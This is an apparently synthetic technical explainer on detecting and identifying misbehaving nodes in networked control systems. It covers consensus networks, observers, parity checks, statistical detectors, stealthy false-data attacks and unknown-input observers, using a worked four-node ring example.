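# Fault detection and identification of misbehaving nodes in networked control systems

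## The problem: finding the misbehaving member of a network from its signals

A control system measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat does all of this in one device. In a networked control system, the sensors, controllers and motors are separate and communicate over a wired or wireless network. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022), in *Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems*, note that such systems typically have several decision-makers, each with information the others lack. They have to coordinate by exchanging messages, so a wrong message from one can mislead the rest.

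A platoon, a line of vehicles that keep a set spacing under automatic control, is a typical case. Platoons fit more traffic onto a road and save energy. *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) models each vehicle by its position, speed and acceleration. The vehicles radio these numbers to one another, and each follower's controller uses them to keep its distance. Because each vehicle brakes and accelerates partly in response to these numbers, a false one makes the vehicle that receives it react wrongly, and the vehicles behind then react to that vehicle's motion.

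Power grids have the same structure on a larger scale. In December 2025, attackers got into the internal networks of substations at Polish renewable-energy farms and damaged the firmware of controllers there (The Hacker News, 2026). The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing electricity. A member that stays in contact and sends plausible but wrong numbers is harder to detect than one that loses contact. Control theorists study whether the other members can tell, from the signals they already receive, that something is wrong and which member is responsible.

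### The model

Call each member of the network a node, and give node i a single number x_i(t), its state at time step t. (A vehicle needs three numbers, but one is enough to explain the theory.) The list of all n states is x(t). In a healthy linear network each node's next state is a weighted sum of present states:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

Here A is an n-by-n table of weights. Row i is node i's update rule, and the entry in row i, column j is the weight that node i gives to node j's value. If node j sends nothing to node i, that entry must be zero. The nonzero entries therefore define a directed graph of the network, with a dot for each node and an arrow from j to i wherever node i uses node j's value.

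Now let a set K of nodes misbehave. Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010), in *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*, write the network as

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B_K u_K(t)

y_j(t) = C_j x(t)

The vector u_K(t) lists the amount each misbehaving node adds to its own update at step t. The matrix B_K matches each amount to its node, with one column for each node in K that has a 1 in that node's row and zeros elsewhere. In the second equation, y_j(t) is what the observing node j measures, and C_j picks out the states that node j can see. Sundaram and Hadjicostis use nearly the same equations in *Distributed Function Calculation via Linear Iterations in the Presence of Malicious Agents* (2008), and let each node see its own state as well as its neighbours'. The observing node doesn't know K or u_K, but it does know A, which is a strong assumption in a large network.

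A ring of four nodes, 1-2-3-4-1, is small enough to work through by hand. Every node averages its own value and those of its two neighbours, with weight 1/3 each:

```
           1  1  0  1
A = 1/3 ·  1  1  1  0
           0  1  1  1
           1  0  1  1
```

The zeros show that nodes 1 and 3 have no direct link, and neither do nodes 2 and 4. Let node 1 be the observing node. It sees x_1, x_2 and x_4 but not x_3, so

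```
        1  0  0  0
C_1 =   0  1  0  0
        0  0  0  1
```

If node 3 misbehaves, B_K is the single column (0, 0, 1, 0) and u_K(t) is one number, u_3(t). Node 3's update becomes

x_3(t+1) = (x_2(t) + x_3(t) + x_4(t))/3 + u_3(t)

Node 1 never sees u_3 or x_3. Whatever it learns about node 3 has to come through nodes 2 and 4.

### Consensus, and how one node can steer it

The ring is a consensus network, meaning that its nodes average repeatedly until they all hold the same value. Engineers use this method to make vehicles agree on a speed, to synchronise clocks and to combine sensor readings without a central computer. It works if the weights in each row of A are nonnegative and sum to 1, and some power of A has only positive entries. The second condition means that after enough steps every node's value has influenced every other's. The common value is then a weighted average of the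 starting values. It is the plain average if each column of A also sums to 1 (Pasqualetti, 2007, *Distributed Intrusion Detection for Secure Consensus Computations*), as each column of the ring's matrix does.

Suppose node 3 starts at 9 and the others at 0. The average is 2.25, and if every node follows the rule, all the values soon get close to it. Now suppose node 3 ignores its neighbours and holds its value at 9. The table compares the two runs. Nodes 2 and 4 share a column because their values are equal throughout both runs.

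| Step | All follow the rule: x_1 | x_2 and x_4 | x_3 | Node 3 holds 9: x_1 | x_2 and x_4 | x_3 | u_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 5 | 9 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.33 | 4.44 | 5.78 | 9 | 2.15 |

By step 20 node 1 has climbed to 8.86, and all the nodes end up at 9.

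The same thing happens in every consensus network. Let node i add the input u_i(t) = c − A_i x(t), where A_i is row i of A and c is any constant. The input cancels whatever the rule prescribes, so node i's value is c from the next step on. The remaining nodes, whose values form the list x_h, then follow

x_h(t+1) = Q x_h(t) + R c

where Q holds the weights they give one another and R the weights they give node i. Each row of Q together with its entry in R sums to 1, so if all the remaining nodes are at c, they stay there. To see that they actually get there, look at their distance from c. At each step Q multiplies that distance, and the powers of Q shrink to zero because part of the weight in every row eventually leaks to node i, directly or by way of other nodes. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove this for any consensus matrix. In the ring the largest eigenvalue of Q is (1 + √2)/3, about 0.80,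 so in the long run the distance to 9 shrinks by about a fifth per step. Giving node i a smaller weight would slow the drift but would not stop it. And if node i keeps changing its value, the network may never agree on anything.

In the table, node 1 receives the same numbers at steps 0 and 1 in both runs. It therefore cannot detect node 3's misbehavior before step 2, when nodes 2 and 4 are at 4 instead of 2. The added input also fades. Once the other nodes are close to 9, node 3 is nearly following the rule, so measurements from then on would show almost nothing wrong.

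Networks that estimate something together have a similar weakness. Doostmohammadian and Rabiee (2026), in *Distributed Observer-based Fault Detection over Intelligent Networked Multi-Vehicle Systems*, study automated vehicles that pool partial measurements to track the human-driven vehicles around them, and warn that a single compromised node can disrupt the whole estimate. Pasqualetti describes a case in which the affected robots cannot detect the misbehaviour from the distances they measure. The robots spread out evenly along a line, and each knows only the distance to its immediate neighbours. A malicious robot that moves towards one end pushes every robot on that side to the end point.

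### Why misbehaviour enters as an unknown input

An added number u can describe any breakdown in how a node updates its state, because u is the difference between the value the node adopts next and the value the rule would have given.

*Failure Detection and Identification in Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Massoumnia, Verghese and Willsky, 1986) had used this method for single machines. If an actuator (a motor or valve that carries out commands) does not respond, the added input is minus the command. If it has a constant bias b, the input is b, and if it jams at a value h, the input is h minus the command. A change in the machine's own dynamics amounts to an input that depends on the state. The theory lets the input be any function of time, so the designer does not have to list in advance how a part might fail. The drawback is that the design does not use what engineers know about how such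 parts usually fail.

In a network, the same modelling device covers both nodes that use the wrong weights and broken links. If the link from node i to node j corrupts a message, node j computes a wrong state, and this counts as misbehaviour by node j in the model, although node j's hardware is sound. A maintenance crew that relied on this model might therefore replace the wrong part. Eslami and Yu study attacks of this sort, in which the attacker adds false numbers to the radio messages and leaves the vehicles alone, so their defence runs a separate estimator for each link.

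The model does not count a false starting value as misbehaviour, because a node that misstates its starting value and then follows the rule has u = 0 throughout. If node 3's true reading in the ring were 1 and it started at 9, it would raise the final average by 2 while still following the rule. Sundaram and Hadjicostis set this problem aside because nothing can stop a node from choosing its own starting value. The model also gives each node only one state, which all its neighbours see. Pasqualetti and colleagues consider this realistic where nodes broadcast by radio or measure one another directly. Pirani and colleagues point out that over point-to-point links, an attacker can send different values to different neighbours.

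### Faulty and malicious nodes

The same equations describe a worn-out sensor and a hijacked controller, but the expected inputs differ. Faults occur independently of one another and without knowledge of the network's structure or state. Attackers choose the inputs of malicious nodes, and in the worst case they collude and know the whole network and its current state. The difference also affects which nodes are likely to misbehave. In an example from Pirani and colleagues, one node connects the two halves of a network of n nodes. A single random fault hits that node with probability 1/n, whereas an attacker will target it.

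Papers use "malicious" and "faulty" differently. Sundaram and Hadjicostis use the terms interchangeably for any node with a nonzero input. Pasqualetti and colleagues make the distinction above in their introduction, but their formal definition depends only on the signal. Under that definition, a set of nodes is malicious if its input is unidentifiable, meaning that misbehaviour by a different set could also explain the observing node's measurements. They reason that such an input has to satisfy an exact equation at every step, which a random fault would almost never do. This seems right for faults, but it also classes a careless attacker, whose input is identifiable, as faulty. The informal distinction is more useful to a designer who has to decide what to guard against.

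### Detecting, identifying, tolerating

Detection means concluding that some node is misbehaving, and identification, also called isolation, means working out which one. Identification is harder because an input that escapes detection also escapes identification, while an observing node may detect misbehavior without being able to tell which node is responsible. The number of misbehaving nodes that the others can identify depends on how well connected the network is.

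A network can also tolerate misbehaviour without identifying its source. *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* (2025) divides resilient consensus methods into those that use detectors and "mean-subsequence-reduced" algorithms, in which every well-behaved node discards the most extreme values it receives before averaging. These algorithms are simple and each node can run them locally, but they need a known upper limit on the number of adversaries, and they discard well-behaved nodes' values when those happen to be extreme. They also require each node to have enough neighbours. In the four-node ring, a node that dropped both the highest and the lowest value it received would have only its own value left to average.

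Detection requires more of each node, which must compare its measurements with the predictions of a model of its neighbours, but it allows the misbehaving node to be removed while keeping everyone else's values. *Resilient Average Consensus with Adversaries via Distributed Detection and Recovery* (2024) uses detection because the honest nodes must reach the true average of their starting values, whereas in the general resilient consensus problem any common value will do. Tolerating a misbehaving node without identifying it may be enough for a platoon that has to settle on some safe speed, but not for a network that has to compute a particular number or when someone has to repair the broken unit.

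### Origins

The theory began with single machines. Beard's MIT aeronautics thesis, *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems through Self-Reorganization* (1971), noted that a system with very many parts is likely to suffer a failure even if each part is reliable. Beard designed "detection filters", whose error signals indicate where a failure lies, so that the system could reorganise itself around the broken part. *Failure detection in linear systems* (Jones, 1973), from the same department, developed the filters further. In the 1980s Massoumnia and colleagues recast the problem in geometric terms, working with the sets of states that a failure can affect and that a given combination of measurements does not reveal. They found exact conditions under which a linear filter can single out each failure, and the journal version, *Failure detection and identification* (1989), covers both simultaneous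 failures and failures that occur one at a time. All this work assumed one central filter with access to every measurement. Research moved to networks in 2007, with Pasqualetti's thesis at Pisa in July and a conference paper in December, *Distributed intrusion detection for secure consensus computations* (Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo, 2007). In that work, each node of a consensus network looks for a single intruder, using only the values that the averaging protocol already passes around. A year later Sundaram and Hadjicostis showed how several malicious nodes can conspire against such a network. Computer scientists had by then long studied agreement among unreliable processors, known as the Byzantine generals problem, and control theorists adopted their worst-case opponent, who knows everything and colludes.

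## Residuals: comparing measurements with a model's prediction

An observing node that knows the update rule can compute its neighbours' expected next values and compare them with the values it receives. The difference is a residual, a signal that settles at zero in normal operation and moves away from it when something misbehaves. In the simplest case, which Massoumnia and colleagues describe, two identical sensors measure the same quantity and the residual is the difference between their readings. A nonzero residual shows that one of the sensors has failed, but not which one. Networks rarely have spare sensors, so a mathematical model replaces the second sensor.

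In *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, Chow and Willsky divided fault detection into generating the residual and deciding whether it justifies an alarm. Without noise, any lasting nonzero residual means that something is wrong. Noise makes the residual nonzero even when nothing is wrong, so the decision becomes a statistical problem, and an attacker can disguise its effect on the residual as noise.

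### Building an observer

Node 1 in the four-node ring does not see x_3, so it cannot simply apply the averaging rule to what it knows. An observer fills the gap with an estimate x̂(t) of the whole state. The usual design is the Luenberger observer, and it starts as a plain copy of the network model:

x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t)

The trouble with a plain copy is its starting value. If it starts wrong, the error e(t) = x(t) − x̂(t) follows e(t+1) = A e(t), and in a consensus network that error never dies out, because A only averages it. A copy of the ring that starts out wrong by 9 at node 3 ends up wrong by 2.25 at every node. The observer therefore corrects the copy at each step, in proportion to the gap between what it measures and what it expected to measure:

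x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + L r(t)

r(t) = y(t) − C x̂(t)

The gap r(t) is the residual. The gain L is a table of numbers that the designer chooses, with one row for each state and one column for each measurement. Subtracting the observer's equation from the network's gives

e(t+1) = (A − LC) e(t) + B_K u_K(t)

r(t) = C e(t)

The state x(t) cancels, so the error and the residual depend only on past errors and the misbehaviour. If the powers of A − LC shrink to zero, the initial error fades and only the effect of u_K remains.

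For the ring, a convenient choice is to make the three columns of L equal to columns 1, 2 and 4 of A. The observer then applies the ordinary averaging rule to the measured values of x_1, x_2 and x_4, and uses its own estimate only for x_3. If node 3 is the only one to misbehave, the error equations reduce to

e_3(t+1) = e_3(t)/3 + u_3(t)

r_2(t+1) = r_4(t+1) = e_3(t)/3

where r_2 and r_4 are the residuals for the values of nodes 2 and 4. The table applies this observer to the two runs of the previous section, in which node 3 starts at 9 and then either follows the rule or holds its value. The observer begins with the guess x̂_3 = 0.

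| Step | r_2 when all follow the rule | r_2 when node 3 holds 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 1.89 |

At step 1 the residuals are equal, because a wrong guess about node 3's starting value has the same effect as misbehaviour. They differ from step 2 onward. In the healthy run the residual shrinks by two thirds at each step. When node 3 misbehaves, it soon shrinks by only about a fifth per step, at the same rate as node 3's added input.

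### When the error can shrink to zero

Whether a suitable L exists depends on observability. A system is observable if no two different starting states produce the same measurements. This holds when the n columns of the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA², …, CA^(n−1) are linearly independent. The designer can then choose L to make the error fade as fast as desired. The ring is observable. Node 2's next value depends on x_3, so node 1 can compute x_3(t) = 3x_2(t+1) − x_1(t) − x_2(t).

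Now suppose that node 1 could measure only its own value. Nodes 2 and 4 affect nodes 1 and 3 only through the sum of their values, so node 1 could not determine the difference between them. That difference shrinks to a third of its size at each step by itself, so an observer could still converge to the right estimate. But if node 2 added some amount to its update while node 4 subtracted the same amount, node 1's measurements would not change. An observer whose error goes to zero therefore doesn't guarantee that misbehaviour can be detected. Observability doesn't guarantee it either, since a well-chosen input can cancel its own effect on the measurements even in an observable network.

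A fast observer is also more sensitive to measurement noise, because its large gain feeds that noise into the estimate. The Kalman filter is the observer whose gain minimises the expected squared error for known noise levels. A deadbeat observer instead brings the error to exactly zero in a fixed number of steps. *Deadbeat observer* (2010) gives an algorithm for computing a deadbeat gain in a linear system with one measured output. The ring also has a deadbeat gain, which removes any starting error in two steps.

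### Checking a window of measurements directly

The deadbeat observer uses only the last few measurements, which raises the question of whether an observer is necessary at all. Parity-space methods do without one. Take the measurements from s consecutive steps and stack them into one long list Y. In a healthy network Y = O x(t), where O is the stack C, CA, …, CA^(s−1). The designer then looks for a matrix P with

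P O = 0

so that P Y = 0 whatever the state was. Each row of P is a parity check, and the unknown starting state cancels out of it. Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, describe this geometrically. All healthy data lie on a flat surface, and a check measures how far new data stick out from it. (With enough healthy recordings, an engineer can estimate that surface without knowing A.)

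A window of s steps with m measurements per step gives sm − n independent checks on a system with n states, if the system is observable and the window is long enough. This agrees with the limit in *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026). For the ring, a window of three steps gives 3 × 3 − 4 = 5 checks. Two of them test only node 1's own arithmetic. The other three exist because node 1 can infer x_3 in two ways, from node 2's next value or from node 4's.

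| Check | What node 1 compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| q_24 | x_3 inferred from node 2 with x_3 inferred from node 4 | 3u_2(t) − 3u_4(t) |
| q_23 | x_3 inferred from node 2 with node 3's rule | u_3(t) + 3u_2(t+1) − u_2(t) |
| q_34 | x_3 inferred from node 4 with node 3's rule | u_3(t) + 3u_4(t+1) − u_4(t) |

Each check is labelled with the two nodes whose misbehaviour it can detect. In the run where node 3 holds its value at 9, q_23 equals 6, the amount node 3 added at step 0, as soon as the measurements of step 2 arrive. In the healthy run, q_23 is zero from the start.

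Parity checks and observers are closely related. In the ring, the observer's residual satisfies

r_2(t+2) = r_2(t+1)/3 + q_23(t)/3

so it is a running total of parity checks in which older ones count for less and less. Gustafsson, in *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*, derives a formal relationship between parity space and the Kalman filter. Nyberg and Nielsen, in *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis*, show that a suitably extended parity method can produce every possible linear residual generator. Earlier extensions could not.

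The practical difference between parity checks and observers is how well they suppress noise. Massoumnia and colleagues call the idea behind parity checks exceedingly simple, but object that a fixed window leaves the designer little freedom to suppress noise. To see this in the ring, suppose that each measurement has independent noise with standard deviation σ, and that node 3 adds a constant c at every step. The check q_23 then has an average of c and a standard deviation of about 3.8σ, mainly because it multiplies one measurement by three. The observer's residual r_2 settles around c/2, but its standard deviation is only about 1.1σ, so the effect of the misbehaviour relative to the noise is about 1.7 times as large in r_2 as in q_23.

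### Working out which node is responsible

A single residual can show that something is wrong. To identify the misbehaving node, the designer needs several residuals that respond differently to different nodes.

The pattern of nonzero structured residuals identifies the misbehaving node. If only one node misbehaves in the ring, node 2 disturbs q_24 and q_23, node 3 disturbs q_23 and q_34, and node 4 disturbs q_24 and q_34. Node 1 can look up the pattern in a table. Only very specific inputs break these patterns. For example, if node 2 adds an amount that shrinks to exactly a third at each step, q_23 stays at zero.

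The table can identify the wrong node when two nodes misbehave. If nodes 2 and 4 add the same amounts, q_24 stays at zero while the other two checks do not, and the pattern matches a fault at node 3, even though node 3 is working correctly. Massoumnia and colleagues warn that with some codes of this kind, simultaneous failures lead to the wrong component. Their safest code has one residual for each suspected component, sensitive only to that component. It handles simultaneous failures but is the hardest to achieve, because each residual must be unaffected by all the other suspected components. Designers usually build it with observers that are unaffected by chosen inputs.

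Directional residuals need only one observer, whose residual is a vector. In the Beard-Jones filter, the designer chooses L so that each fault moves the residual along its own fixed line, even if the fault's size varies over time. The ring observer above happens to have this property. The pair (r_2, r_4) moves along (1, 0) when node 2 misbehaves, along (0, 1) when node 4 does, and along (1, 1) when node 3 does.

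When several faults occur at once, the residual is a sum of such movements. Jia, Trentelman and Camlibel (2020), in *Fault detection and isolation for linear structured systems*, explain when this sum can be separated. If the directions are linearly independent, the residual splits into one component per fault in only one way, and a nonzero component means that its fault has occurred. Each suspect's direction is the first nonzero vector in the sequence Cb, CAb, CA²b and so on, where b is the suspect's column of B_K. The ring has three suspects but only two useful dimensions, so the directions cannot all be independent. A residual along (1, 1) may come from node 3, or from nodes 2 and 4 acting together. The parity checks had the same ambiguity, and no other type of residual would remove it, because node 1's measurements fit both explanations. If node 1 can rule out any one of the three suspects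 beforehand, it can separate the other two, because their directions are independent.

### Noise, false alarms and delay

Real measurements are noisy, so even a healthy residual keeps moving around zero. If the noise is Gaussian and the observer is a Kalman filter, the residuals at different steps are independent, with mean zero and a known covariance matrix Σ. The chi-squared test combines the m entries of the residual into one number,

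z(t) = r(t)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ r(t)

and raises an alarm when z(t) exceeds a threshold α. Dividing by the covariance puts all measurements on the same scale, so the threshold depends only on m and on the false-alarm rate that the operator accepts. For one measurement and a rate of 1%, α is 6.63. A rate of 5% lowers it to 3.84. The average wait between false alarms is the inverse of the rate, as *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) notes. One per cent sounds strict, but a node that takes ten samples a second would raise a false alarm every ten seconds.

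For a single residual r with unit variance, the test raises an alarm when r² exceeds 6.63, meaning r is more than 2.58 standard deviations from zero. If a fault shifts the residual by one standard deviation and keeps it there, the test flags about 6% of steps instead of 1%. The first alarm then takes 17 steps on average, and the operator has no quick way to tell it from a false one.

Averaging the residuals makes the fault much easier to detect. The mean of 25 residuals has a standard deviation of 0.2, while the shift remains 1, five times as large. With the threshold again set for 1% false alarms, the test on the mean detects the fault about 99% of the time. Summing the 25 squared residuals detects it about two-thirds of the time, because squaring discards the sign, and a bias shifts every residual in the same direction. But if an attacker alternates between upward and downward shifts, they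 cancel in the mean, and only the sum of squares can detect them.

Averaging delays detection, and the delay is worst for large faults. A shift of four standard deviations triggers the single-sample test at the first step with a probability of 92%. A moving average over 25 steps includes only one faulty sample by then, so it triggers an alarm with a probability of about 4%.

Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) tests avoid a fixed window. They keep a running total,

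S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − b)

and raise an alarm when S(t) passes a threshold τ, after which the total restarts from zero. The constant b cancels the normal size of z. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, prove that with b above m, the average of z, the total does not grow without limit in a healthy system. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning physical machinery under the control of networked computers.) With one measurement and b = 1.5, a bias of one standard deviation raises the average of z from 1 to 2. The total then climbs by about half a unit per step until it reaches τ, and a larger fault gets there sooner.

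No exact formula links τ to the false-alarm rate, so Murguia and Ruths compute the rate by dividing the range of S into small intervals and treating S as a random walk between them. On a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors, thresholds chosen for a 2% false-alarm rate gave actual rates between 1.8% and 2.0%. Holding false alarms to 2% required τ = 12.3 when b was 5% above its minimum, but only 4.1 when b was twice the minimum. A small b makes the test more sensitive to slight, persistent faults, but S must then reach a higher threshold to raise an alarm.

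Sampling faster does not help the chi-squared test detect a steady drift. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) considers the limit as the time between samples goes to zero. The test adds up squared changes in the signal, and the drift's contribution to that sum shrinks relative to the noise until the test measures only noise. A detector that compares the likelihood of the whole signal with and without an attack can still detect the drift, but it needs a specific attack to compare against, which a defender seldom has.

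### What an attacker can do without raising an alarm

A threshold high enough to allow for noise also lets small attacks go undetected, and small errors can accumulate. The studies below assume the attacker can falsify measurements, as someone who controls every radio link into a node could. In the worst case, the attacker also knows the model, the observer and the threshold.

Such an attacker can decide what the residual will be. They compute the observer's expected measurement, C x̂(t), and send that value plus a small offset, so that z(t) never exceeds α. The correction term in the observer now carries the attacker's offset instead of information about the true state. The error equation changes from one governed by A − LC to

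e(t+1) = A e(t) − L a(t) + noise

where a(t) is the offset. The observer was stable because of its corrections, and these have gone. Everything depends on whether A is stable by itself.

If A is unstable, Murguia and Ruths show that the error can grow without limit while the detector stays silent. If A is stable, the error that the attack causes has a ceiling. For a system with a single state, |A| < 1, and a residual whose standard deviation is σ, the ceiling is

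|L| σ √α / (1 − |A|)

With A = 0.9, L = 0.5, σ = 1 and the usual α of 6.63, that is about 12.9, or five times the largest residual that raises no alarm. This result does not apply to a consensus network. There, each row of A sums to 1, so A has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 and small pushes in the same direction can add up indefinitely.

A cumulative-sum test lowers the ceiling, because an attacker must keep z at or below b in the long run to avoid alarms, and b is usually smaller than α. The ceilings differ by a factor of √(α/b), which is 1.5 to 2.1 for two measurements and false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%. The paper's text gives the factor as "at least two times", which the formula does not support at a 10% false-alarm rate. To avoid an alarm at the start of the attack, the attacker would also need to know the current value of S, which the detector never transmits.

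A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate has less than a 1% chance of going 500 steps without an alarm, so a long run without one is suspicious. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) therefore studies attackers who keep the alarm rate unchanged. If the operator monitors only that rate, the attacker can make the false measurement arbitrarily large on the few steps where an alarm is due anyway. If those steps are excluded and A is stable, the errors stay inside an ellipsoid that a standard optimisation program can compute. Its size depends on A, the gain, the covariance of the residual, the threshold and the noise.

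Further tests on the mean and covariance of the residual also restrict what the attacker can do on the alarm steps, but the limits are loose. At a 5% false-alarm rate, where the alarm threshold is 3.84, they guarantee only that the squared residual stays below 25 at least 96% of the time. The designer can also shrink the ellipsoid by reducing the observer gain. A gain of zero would block the attacker completely, but the observer would then ignore every measurement, so the optimisation needs a minimum standard for normal operation.

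In *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026) replace Gaussian noise with disturbances of a known maximum size, so a threshold can be set that never causes false alarms. They find that this threshold is nearly always too high. In their two-state example, the estimation error is at most 1.22 in normal operation, while the bound under an undetected attack is 19.37. Lowering the threshold reduces the bound under attack linearly, but even at a threshold of zero it would be about 5, because the disturbances continue and the observer can no longer correct for them.

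A simulation showed the consequences for a safety filter, a program that overrides any command likely to lead to a dangerous state. When the filter allowed for an error of 1.22, the attacker shifted the estimate until the system looked safe, and the real state entered the region the filter was supposed to keep it out of. Allowing for an error of 19.37 kept the system safe but probably reduced performance. In tests on 1,000 random systems, Stafström and colleagues could often cut the threshold by a quarter without significantly increasing false alarms. In the two-state example, a cut of that size would lower the bound only to about 15.8.

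Some attacks can work without full control of the residual. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) studies an attacker who adds a constant bias to the measurements, chosen to be hardest to notice for a given amount of damage. The residual crossed the threshold when the attack began, then quickly fell back and stayed below it. A randomly chosen bias that did equal damage kept the residual above the threshold. A detector may therefore have only a few time steps to catch the well-chosen bias, and an operator who dismisses a brief alarm as noise will miss it.

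An attack is harder to hide when the residuals are tested in more varied ways. The detector in *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) uses only the signs of the residuals, and in simulation it exposed an attack that did not change the alarm rate of a cumulative-sum test. But according to *When Stealth Requires Memory* (2026), when the noise is Gaussian, some altered residuals have exactly the same statistics as healthy ones, so no test on the residuals can tell them apart.

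Every detector will miss some attacks, so some designers try to limit the effect of missed attacks rather than detect as many as possible. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives a method for choosing a detector that limits how far missed attacks can move the state, even when the defender knows the noise distribution only roughly.

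## Banks of unknown-input observers that single out one node

An unknown-input observer is an observer whose estimation error goes to zero whatever values a chosen set of unknown inputs takes, so the nodes that produce those inputs do not affect its residual. Engineers run a bank of these observers in parallel, each designed to be insensitive to a different node. If one residual stays at zero while all the others become nonzero, the misbehaving node is probably the one to which that residual is insensitive.

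Control engineers began designing unknown-input observers in the 1970s to estimate a machine's state despite disturbances they could not measure, and applied them to fault detection in the early 1980s. *Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (Chen, 1995) gives a version that needs only matrix algebra, and later studies of networks use the same equations.

### Designing the observer

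Split the unknown inputs into those that the observer should ignore, d(t), and those that it should sense, u(t):

x(t+1) = A x(t) + E d(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Each column of E is the direction in which one ignored input pushes the state. To ignore node 2 in the four-node ring, E is the single column (0, 1, 0, 0). The observer keeps an internal state z(t) and adds a multiple of the latest measurement to it:

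z(t+1) = F z(t) + (L + FH) y(t)

x̂(t) = z(t) + H y(t)

Chen's version has one more term, for known control inputs, which a consensus network lacks. The designer chooses the tables H and L. Writing T = I − HC, where I is the identity matrix, the designer then sets

F = TA − LC

The estimation error e = x − x̂ equals Tx − z. After substitution, every term in x cancels and leaves

e(t+1) = F e(t) + TE d(t) + TB u(t)

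The powers of F must shrink to zero, so that a wrong initial guess fades. To keep d out of the error, TE must be zero, which is the same as

HCE = E

If there are no unknown inputs, we can choose H = 0, which gives T = I and reduces the design to the Luenberger observer of the previous section.

One solution is H = E[(CE)ᵀCE]⁻¹(CE)ᵀ. When the ring's observer ignores node 2, this H has a single nonzero entry, a 1 that copies the measured x_2 into the estimate, while T deletes row 2 of A. The observer takes node 2's value from the measurement and never uses node 2's update rule, so it makes no difference whether node 2 follows it. With L equal to columns 1, 2 and 4 of TA, the errors are

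e_3(t+1) = e_3(t)/3 + u_3(t)

r_4(t+1) = e_3(t)/3 + u_4(t)

and u_2 appears in neither. Swapping the roles of nodes 2 and 4 gives an observer that ignores node 4.

Chen's observer has n states, as many as the system, although n − m can be enough when there are m measurements. The extra states leave more free parameters in L, which the designer can use to suppress noise or to give each fault its own direction in the residual. In a three-state example that Chen reworks, an earlier design had one state and one free parameter, so setting how fast the error decays left nothing else to choose.

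### When the observer exists

Chen proves that two conditions are necessary and sufficient. The first is

rank(CE) = rank(E)

where the rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent columns. CE is the mark that the ignored inputs leave on the measurements at the very next step. Each input must leave such a mark, and no input's mark may be a combination of the others'. It follows that an observer cannot ignore more independent inputs than it has independent measurements. In a network where every node has one state, the condition holds exactly when the observing node directly receives the value of every node it wants to ignore.

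The second condition rules out unstable invariant zeros. In discrete time, the matrix

```
zI − A   E
  C      0
```

must have linearly independent columns for every complex number z with |z| ≥ 1. If the columns are dependent at some z, the ignored inputs can drive a hidden motion of the state that is multiplied by z at each step while the measurements stay at zero. A hidden motion with |z| < 1 dies out, and the estimate becomes correct again without any help from the measurements. If |z| is 1 or more, the motion persists or grows, and no observer can correct for it.

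The ring has a harmless zero of this kind. Suppose node 1's observer ignores nodes 2 and 4 together, and node 3 starts at 9 while all the others start at 0. Nodes 2 and 4 can hide node 3's value by each subtracting 3 from their first update, 1 from the second, 1/3 from the third, and so on, so that node 1 receives only zeros. But node 3's value shrinks to a third at each step, so an estimate of zero is soon nearly right.

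In a consensus network, the rank condition guarantees that the zeros are stable. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that the zeros are stable whenever the observing node receives the values of all the misbehaving nodes, so an unknown-input observer exists for any set of the observing node's neighbours. The rank condition fails for a node further away.

### Ignoring a node that is out of sight

Node 1 does not directly receive node 3's value. Node 3's input direction is E = (0, 0, 1, 0), so CE is a column of zeros and no H can satisfy HCE = E. The input u_3(t) changes x_3(t+1), but the change does not reach node 1 until step t+2, through the values of nodes 2 and 4. An observer that has to estimate the whole state at step t+1 therefore cannot get x_3 right.

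It can if it is allowed to wait. Sundaram, in *Fault-Tolerant and Secure Control Systems*, designs observers that estimate x(t) from measurements up to step t+δ. Let J_δ be the matrix that gives the effect of the ignored inputs in steps t to t+δ on the measurements in those steps. The rank condition becomes

rank(J_δ) − rank(J_(δ−1)) = number of ignored inputs

With δ = 1 this is Chen's condition. For node 3 the difference is 0 when δ = 1 and 1 when δ = 2, so one more step of measurements is enough. The designer raises δ until the condition holds, and can stop at δ = n because a longer delay won't help. The requirement on invariant zeros stays the same. In the ring, node 1's calculation of x_3(t) from node 2's next value is a delayed observer, because it gives the right value however node 3 misbehaves, as long as node 2 follows its rule. Al-Enezi's *State Observation and Unknown Input and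 Output Disturbance Estimation* develops delayed estimators for networked control systems in which the ordinary rank condition fails.

Detection doesn't require x_3 at all, however. Massoumnia and colleagues point out that a residual needs only some part of the state that can be estimated despite the ignored input, and the designer is free to look for that part. In the ring it is the difference w = x_2 − x_4. Nodes 2 and 4 give the same weight to node 3, so subtracting one from the other removes node 3 altogether:

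w(t+1) = w(t)/3 + u_2(t) − u_4(t)

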